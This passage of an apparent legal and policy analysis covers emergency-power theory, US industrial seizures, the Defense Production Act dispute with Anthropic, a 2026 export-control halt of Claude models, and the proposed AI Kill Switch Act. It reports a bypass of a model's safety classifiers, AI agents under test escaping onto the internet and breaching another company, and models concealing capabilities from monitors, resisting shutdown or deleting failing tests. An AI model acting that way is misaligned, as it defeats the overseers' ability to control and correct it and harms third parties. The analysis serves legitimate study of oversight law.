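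He wants legislators to design new kinds of review when ordinary courts cannot handle a case. One of his examples is the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which Britain created in 1997 to hear appeals involving national security. A lawyer with security clearance can examine secret evidence there and challenge it on behalf of the person appealing. The lawyer generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person afterwards, but the government at least has to defend its case before someone who has seen it.

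Dyzenhaus also criticises indemnity acts, which Gross sees as a way for the public to pass judgment. An act that protects a whole class of officials can remove their liability before anyone has examined what each of them did. The act of 1863 came close to this by making the president's order a defence to lawsuits over arrests.

The obvious objection is that judges often give way in a crisis. Six justices did so in *Korematsu*, and when Taney refused to in *Merryman*, the army ignored him. If judges are likely to defer, requiring review of everything may produce more of the grey holes that Dyzenhaus fears. Dyzenhaus can reply that Taney's ruling still put a precise legal objection on record, which Lincoln felt he had to answer before Congress. That is a real benefit, though it came too late to free Merryman in May.

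### Leaving it to politics

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges are right to defer to the executive in an emergency. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that only the executive has the information and speed to respond, and that judges are poorly placed to tell a necessary measure from an excessive one. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) extends the argument to modern government in general, claiming that law does little to restrain a president but politics does a good deal. Presidents need public support, so they have reason to show good faith, for instance by appointing members of the other party to important posts.

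*The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008), a study of parliamentary and presidential systems, finds that political controls can sometimes work faster and better than legal ones. Lincoln, for example, answered to Congress even though he disregarded Chief Justice Taney's ruling that he could not suspend habeas corpus. But political restraint itself depends on law. A president has to worry about the next election only if the law guarantees that it will take place and that opponents can campaign freely. Even then, voters may do little to protect people they fear.

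The legal scholar Stephen Holmes questions whether flexibility improves the response to an emergency. In *In Case of Emergency* (2009), he points out that emergency manuals rely on rules worked out in advance, such as the instruction to put on your own oxygen mask before helping a child. People who are frightened and in a hurry make predictable mistakes that rules help prevent. Posner and Vermeule could reply that airlines know what a loss of cabin pressure looks like, while a government may face something entirely new. But even in a new emergency, officials can follow rules about recording their reasons and getting a second opinion.

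*The Bound Executive* (2021) finds that courts, legislatures and regional governments restrained national leaders in many countries during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can restrain the executive in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about a sudden attack or a secret threat, because judges and legislators could see much of the information about the virus for themselves.

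### Emergency constitutions and deaths in disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions now contain emergency provisions. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, asked whether these provisions save lives. Their data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, including each country only in years when a natural disaster affected at least one in every thousand of its people.

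They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, on what grounds, and who must consent. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared the number of people killed, adjusting for the number affected and for differences in population, income and form of government.

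Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters when the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this result. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall. In more serious disasters, governments with broader emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims.

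The result doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths. It was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which is puzzling if using the powers causes the harm. Constitutions that grant broad powers may be more common in countries whose governments tolerate little criticism and prepare badly for disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether drafters in disaster-prone countries had granted more power and found no sign of it, but this rules out only one alternative explanation. Floods and earthquakes also differ from wars and rebellions, in which an enemy may exploit any delay.

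*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, tests whether officials with ample lawful powers stay within the law. Of the 853 emergency declarations it examines, 115, or about one in seven, were unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. Among emergencies that arose from domestic events, unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

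This pattern partly reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies during that period. Unlawful behaviour was again more likely where emergency provisions were more permissive and, surprisingly, where the rule of law was stronger. The finding on permissive provisions runs against Machiavelli's argument, which would predict fewer breaches where the law allows more.

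These findings support having narrow emergency powers rather than broad ones, but not abolishing them altogether. The study of disaster deaths compared constitutions that had emergency provisions, so it cannot show how a government would behave if it could respond to a crisis only by breaking the law.

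## How governments seize and direct private industry

A government that needs coal, ships or computing power in an emergency usually has to get them from private companies. Most of the time it can buy them. When a company refuses or cannot deliver fast enough, governments have five tools, listed from mildest to most forceful.

| Tool | What the government does | What it could mean for an AI company |
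|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Moves its own order to the front of the queue | The army gets access to a model before other customers |
| Allocation | Decides who may have a scarce good, and how much | An agency divides up chips or computing time |
| Compelled contract | Makes a firm accept work it would have refused | The company must serve a customer it turned down |
| Temporary operation | Takes possession of the firm, runs it and later returns it | A federal manager controls the data centres for some months |
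| Ownership | Buys or takes the business for good | The state owns the models, the chips and the company |

The owners stay in charge until the government takes possession. Outright government ownership can last for decades. Britain took over its coal mines in 1947 and sold the industry in 1994.

### Railways and wartime plants

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars jammed the yards around the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson took over most of the country's railways under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime, and made his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, their director general. McAdoo at first left the companies' officers in place, but in May 1918 he replaced the company presidents with federal managers, most of them experienced railwaymen.

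In March 1918 Congress set each railway company's rent at its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. After the armistice McAdoo asked for five more years of federal control, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress rejected both proposals, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920. Federal control had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

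Most seizures in the Second World War were a response to labour disputes. President Franklin Roosevelt began before the United States entered the war. In June 1941 he sent troops to break a strike at the North American Aviation plant in California, and the company had the plant back in about three weeks. When coal miners struck in May 1943, the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, took over the mines, but the owners' managers kept running them. Congress then passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which let the president seize plants useful to the war effort and required him to return each one within 60 days of its production recovering.

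Many owners kept their own books and profits during a seizure, so they had little to claim. One coal company did sue, and in 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the losses it suffered from a wage increase under government control.

Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey an order to extend a union contract. In April 1944, Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over the company's Chicago premises, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government left after two weeks, but Avery still would not comply, so in December the army seized the company's properties in seven cities and kept them until October 1945.

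A district judge ruled the second seizure unlawful because selling goods was not "production" under the 1943 act. An appeals court disagreed, two votes to one, and the army left before the Supreme Court could settle the question. The government ended these seizures when Congress required, but the limit on which businesses it could seize constrained it much less.

### Truman and the steel mills

Early in 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union wanted a raise. The steel companies would not grant it without a large price increase, which President Harry Truman would not allow. On 8 April, hours before a strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government and handled the firms' money as usual. Truman reported the seizure the next day to Congress, which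 took no action.

Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met them. He could also have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. He disliked that law, which Congress had passed over his veto, and the union had already postponed the strike for more than 80 days.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that seizing an industry to prevent a strike was a matter for lawmakers. Congress had considered and rejected giving the president this power in 1947. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, listed earlier presidents who had acted first and gone to Congress afterwards. Truman returned the mills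 at once, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president who acts with the approval of Congress has the most power, because he adds its authority to his own. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category.

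As Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of the North American plant, even though that seizure also lacked clear statutory authority. In the steel case, he wrote that the aircraft company, unlike the steel firms, had been under contract to the government, and that his earlier advocacy did not bind him as a judge. He also suspected that the Constitution's framers left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

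### Seizing an AI laboratory

Suppose a president sends officials to take over a laboratory's data centres because one of its models seems close to escaping its operators' control. If Congress had passed a law allowing such takeovers for 60 days, the laboratory would have little chance of stopping it. The laboratory could still claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but the amount would be hard to settle. Under the railway formula, a company that had lost money for three years would receive nothing, even if investors valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

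Without a statute, the president would have to argue that Congress had been silent, which would put him in Jackson's zone of twilight. His lawyers could say that a spreading AI leaves no time to consult Congress, whereas the steel dispute had been building for months. But Congress let a general power to requisition property lapse in 1953 and has not restored it, which a court could read as a refusal. A section of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a company's plant if the company refuses to fill a military order. That section is meant to obtain goods, so it would be a poor basis for a takeover meant to stop production.

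If Congress had considered a seizure clause and voted for inspections and short pauses instead, a president who ordered a seizure anyway would be in Truman's position. The president would have to show that the Constitution grants a power Congress cannot limit. An attack already under way might support that claim, but a forecast of catastrophe probably would not.

A laboratory that won in court might still not get back what it had lost. The courts took 55 days to undo Truman's order, which was fast for such a large case, and the owners recovered working mills. Officials who seized a laboratory could copy its models on the first day, and returning the buildings would not undo the copying.

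### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953: the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. Of the three that remain, Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III lets the president subsidise production, and Title VII contains definitions and the power to gather information from industry.

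Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that the government regularly uses Title I to have its orders filled first, including orders for software. The president may also require firms to accept contracts, and may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have barely used it since, so courts have rarely had to decide its limits.

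Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act (DPA), adding emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Recent use of Title III supports that description. On 22 October 2026 President Donald Trump said he would invoke the DPA to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

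That same month the administration put $42 million into a gas pipeline to New York and up to $50 million into power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) notes that officials announced these projects alongside Republican congressmen facing re-election contests. The money came from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025 without further direction in the law. These subsidies don't force anyone to do anything, but they show how far a president can stretch "national defense" when he decides what qualifies.

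The Defense Production Act has a sunset clause, and Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, or about once every year and a half. It has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

A stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September, extended the DPA to 11 December 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate had passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. In the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the DPA extension is a single sentence between a food-aid programme and the fees for regulating toxic chemicals. Members who wanted to keep the government open had to vote for the whole bill. A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a power, but here it led to routine renewals and,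 in 2025, a lapse that would have been dangerous in a real emergency.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can now use Title I as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", but he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

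The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, and Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The new condition would require a president to name the emergency publicly. The president would still control the decision, because he declares national emergencies and disasters himself and his health secretary declares public health emergencies.

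### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The first serious threat to use Title I against an AI company was meant to remove limits on how the military could use a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed by the 27th.

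Rozenshtein argues that the law depends on what the government demands. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could say it was buying an existing product on new terms, and the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary would help its case. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the product, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger argument because the wording is broad.

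Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would look much more like demanding a new product. The Defense Production Act does not clearly allow this, and a federal regulation normally lets firms refuse orders for things they do not supply. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of claims to large powers based on vague text, most recently in its 2026 tariff ruling. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free-speech question if choosing how a model behaves is a kind of editorial decision.

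No court had the chance to decide any of this. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day the administration turned to other measures. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within a week, the government had stopped treating Claude as essential and begun treating it as too risky to use.

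The government did have reason to worry that a supplier that can forbid certain uses during a military operation may fail the armed forces when they most need it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, accept this but argue that the department could have bought from a competitor. They also say that the statute they thought Hegseth was using covers adversaries who might sabotage equipment, not suppliers who openly disagree about contract terms. In their view, the government was close to a "partial nationalization" of the industry, because its message to other developers was to accept the Pentagon's terms or face ruin.

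Their prediction proved half right. The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude in the department's systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*).

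The two rulings can both stand because they concern different legal grounds, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors unsure what might qualify.

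The dispute weakens the case for giving a president broad power over AI companies in the hope that he will use it to prevent a catastrophe. A president could use an order under Title I to make a laboratory more or less careful, and the wording of the statute does not favour either use.

### Proposals for state control of AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to become something like defence contractors rather than to be taken over by force, and their leading researchers to work together in secure facilities. He favoured this because he thought a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies and should not command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. In his view, a government at least has a chain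 of command and long experience of keeping military secrets.

"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company, raising its share of the world total from a fifth to a half. The larger lead gives the company time to work on safety. It is doubtful that the DPA allows this. The act's allocation power might cover computing time, but closing five companies' projects and selling their capacity to a rival looks closer to the requisition power that lapsed in 1953.

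In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalization", in which private owners keep their companies while officials gradually take control through contracts, security rules and other legal tools. They thought a single government project was unlikely. Events in 2026 fit this forecast best. The government left the laboratories in private hands, but it tried to dictate Anthropic's contract terms in February and used export controls to make the company withdraw two models in June.

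Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, have argued against merging the leading projects into one, mainly because a small group controlling the only advanced AI could use it to seize power, with no competitor to check them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a huge state project to build superintelligence would be impossible to hide, and that China might respond by sabotaging it or racing to catch up. Aschenbrenner would reply to both that private companies are already racing, with weaker security and less accountability. His point about security is fair, but the one about accountability is less convincing because a secret project would be hard for Congress, the courts or the press to examine.

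*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 opinion article in The New Republic, proposes a milder measure. The president would issue an order appointing non-voting directors to the boards of AI companies. These directors could see every document about AI development and would have to report on the risks. The order would expire after a year unless renewed. The article argues that *Youngstown* does not apply because steel never threatened the existence of the state, and adds that in a true emergency a president could defy the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Taney.

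The article's argument about steel overlooks why Truman lost the case. Congress had not given him the power to seize the mills, and a graver danger would not have changed that. The article is more convincing when it calls for the government to seek information before control. President Joe Biden had statutory authority to do so in 2023, when he issued an order under Title VII of the Defense Production Act requiring AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. The government has since rescinded that order.

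## Legal powers to halt an AI system

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two AI models it had just released. No American statute gave officials the power to halt an AI system, so they used export law, which is meant to keep foreigners from obtaining sensitive goods and know-how.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

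Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

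At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that almost no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sacks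 thought the bypass was far more serious and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon".

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter cited two provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, points out that the second provision is a poor basis for an order covering foreigners of every nationality.

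There was also doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's position plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

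On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask what evidence he had, what Anthropic must do to regain access for its users, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he did so after Anthropic had addressed the risks.

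Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code as Fable, which would mean the emergency was slight. But Anthropic was defending itself, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary. An article in War on the Rocks argues that officials needed a trusted process for evaluating the claim even if they were right about the danger. Such a process would also have helped answer the suspicion that officials were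 punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

The directive influenced other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The general release came about two weeks later. The law professor Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product, which was still offline.

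At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for new models. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that no other department had formally reviewed the June letter and that none needed to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill follows the accommodation model, in which the law provides for an emergency in advance. Congress had not passed it by early December.

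The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill might therefore not cover a laboratory that kept its most powerful model to itself or a developer that gave its model away. The secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions every year and could close such gaps.

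Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down completely. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary would have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

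The secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to act once one of four things had happened:

- The system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
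- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The threshold for deaths and damage is high, but the one for loss of control is very low. Read literally, the loss-of-control trigger could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The main protection against misuse of this clause is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. All four triggers also require the secretary to find that an incident "has occurred". This makes it harder to shut down a company based on a forecast, but it also prevents an official with good evidence of a coming catastrophe from using the power before an incident occurs.

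A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

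Breaking the rules on emergency orders could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. A much larger company could afford to pay for a while, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

Unlike the regulations under Britain's 1920 Act, an order would have no end date and would last until the secretary lifted it or a court overturned it. The bill does not specify what a company must do to resume service, one of the questions Lieu and his colleagues had put to Lutnick.

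A fixed date alone would be a poor solution, because a system that had resisted shutdown would be no safer after 30 days. Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by tying the end of a grounding to a repair. US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. They lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the work each aircraft needed before it could fly. Perez would combine the two approaches. Each order would state the conditions for resuming service and would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary.

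### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

The sponsors gave two reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office: the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and agents under test at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach probably explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the bill's wording.

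The wording probably does not cover the breach, because all four triggers exclude what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they escaped. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because a laboratory that tests whether its model will resist shutdown should not face an emergency order if the model does resist.

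The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the task it had set them, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". The government has the better argument, because the exclusion would otherwise protect a company when its containment had failed. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

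Even a clearer bill would have done little during the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so the secretary would not have known which company to order to stop.

The secretary would also have had trouble finding a trigger under the bill in the June dispute, although the sponsors presented the bill as a response to both incidents. Nobody had reported any deaths or damage, and Fable had not resisted shutdown or, as far as anyone has shown, pursued a goal of its own. It had answered requests that its classifiers should have blocked.

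### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone manages to halt an AI system while it is causing harm. He developed his method on 80 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400 cases under rules he had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements under a set procedure and dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

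Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. An automatic cut-off inside the system was responsible for only 32 of the 241 stops. In most of the others, a company, regulator or court intervened.

The 80% figure depends partly on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also over-represents failures, since shutdowns that prevent harm rarely make the news.

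Perez then sorted the cases by what had been missing. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but in 506 of them nobody had the legal authority to use the existing technology or to make others use it, and in 126 someone would first have had to develop the technology. This split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable than the main result, because his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and a different rule would have counted many of them as technical gaps.

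The pattern reversed for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, as technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. That suggests a law letting officials halt an agent would achieve little unless it also required companies to build the means to do so, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. But most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. The database contains almost nothing resembling an AI catastrophe, and Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped.

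He also examined forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when to resume. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it gives no public authority the power to use it. Vietnam's law is the most complete, because state agencies can themselves require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

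### What a halt needs in practice

An agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that passes the model's instructions to other software. The two often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene, none of which is sufficient alone.

| Where to intervene | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions | Instructions it has already given |
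| The agent's access to a tool | Its use of that tool | The same task, through another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | Another copy, started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's answers | The program, with actions already under way |
| The chips | Computing on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects on other systems |

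Officials therefore need to know before an emergency where a system runs and which companies control each part of it, and they need a way to reach those companies at any hour. The companies need a way to confirm that an order is genuine. Otherwise a criminal could shut down a hospital's software by impersonating the government. No law Perez surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not change that. An order to a developer also cannot recall a model whose weights other people have already downloaded.

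Stopping a machine incorrectly can also cause a disaster. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI system managing a power grid or a hospital's medicines would likewise need a safe way to hand over its work before anyone switched it off.

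Some protections have to work even if the halt comes too late. Perez suggests delaying certain irreversible actions, such as large payments, so a person has time to cancel them. He would also keep essential records where the agent cannot alter them, and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI.

### Emergency planning in China and Britain

China has done more than the United States to fit AI into its general disaster planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that divide the work into four phases: preventing an emergency, watching for early signs of one, responding, and rebuilding. The guidelines also set four levels of severity and recommend that companies monitor their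 models' inputs and outputs in real time.

These guidelines are not binding law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. It recommends that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Under the main 2023 rules, Chinese regulators can already suspend an AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. That power is much better suited to a chatbot producing banned content than to an agent spreading between computers.

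In Britain the pressure has come from outside government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, proposed in 2025 that ministers should be able to make AI companies share information and restrict access to their models in an emergency. Ministers already have broad powers under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which replaced the 1920 Act. They can make emergency regulations when an emergency has happened or is about to, and these lapse after 30 days at most. The act therefore has an end date and allows ministers to act before the harm, the two features most obviously missing from the American bill. But ministers would still need to know which data centre to call, so the proposed power to require information matters at least as much as the power to restrict access.

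### Blocking a model before it exists

These powers apply mainly to systems that companies have already built. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to intervene earlier. A few days before the June directive, he argued in an essay that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He called for a power to block risky training as well in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November.

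Under Amodei's plan, leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators into their laboratories. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Halting training is easier than halting a model in public use. No customers depend on an unfinished model, and its weights are usually in one company's data centres. The evidence for a halt is weaker, though, because nobody can fully test a model before it is finished. Officials would have to rely on earlier models, partial tests and the developer's predictions.

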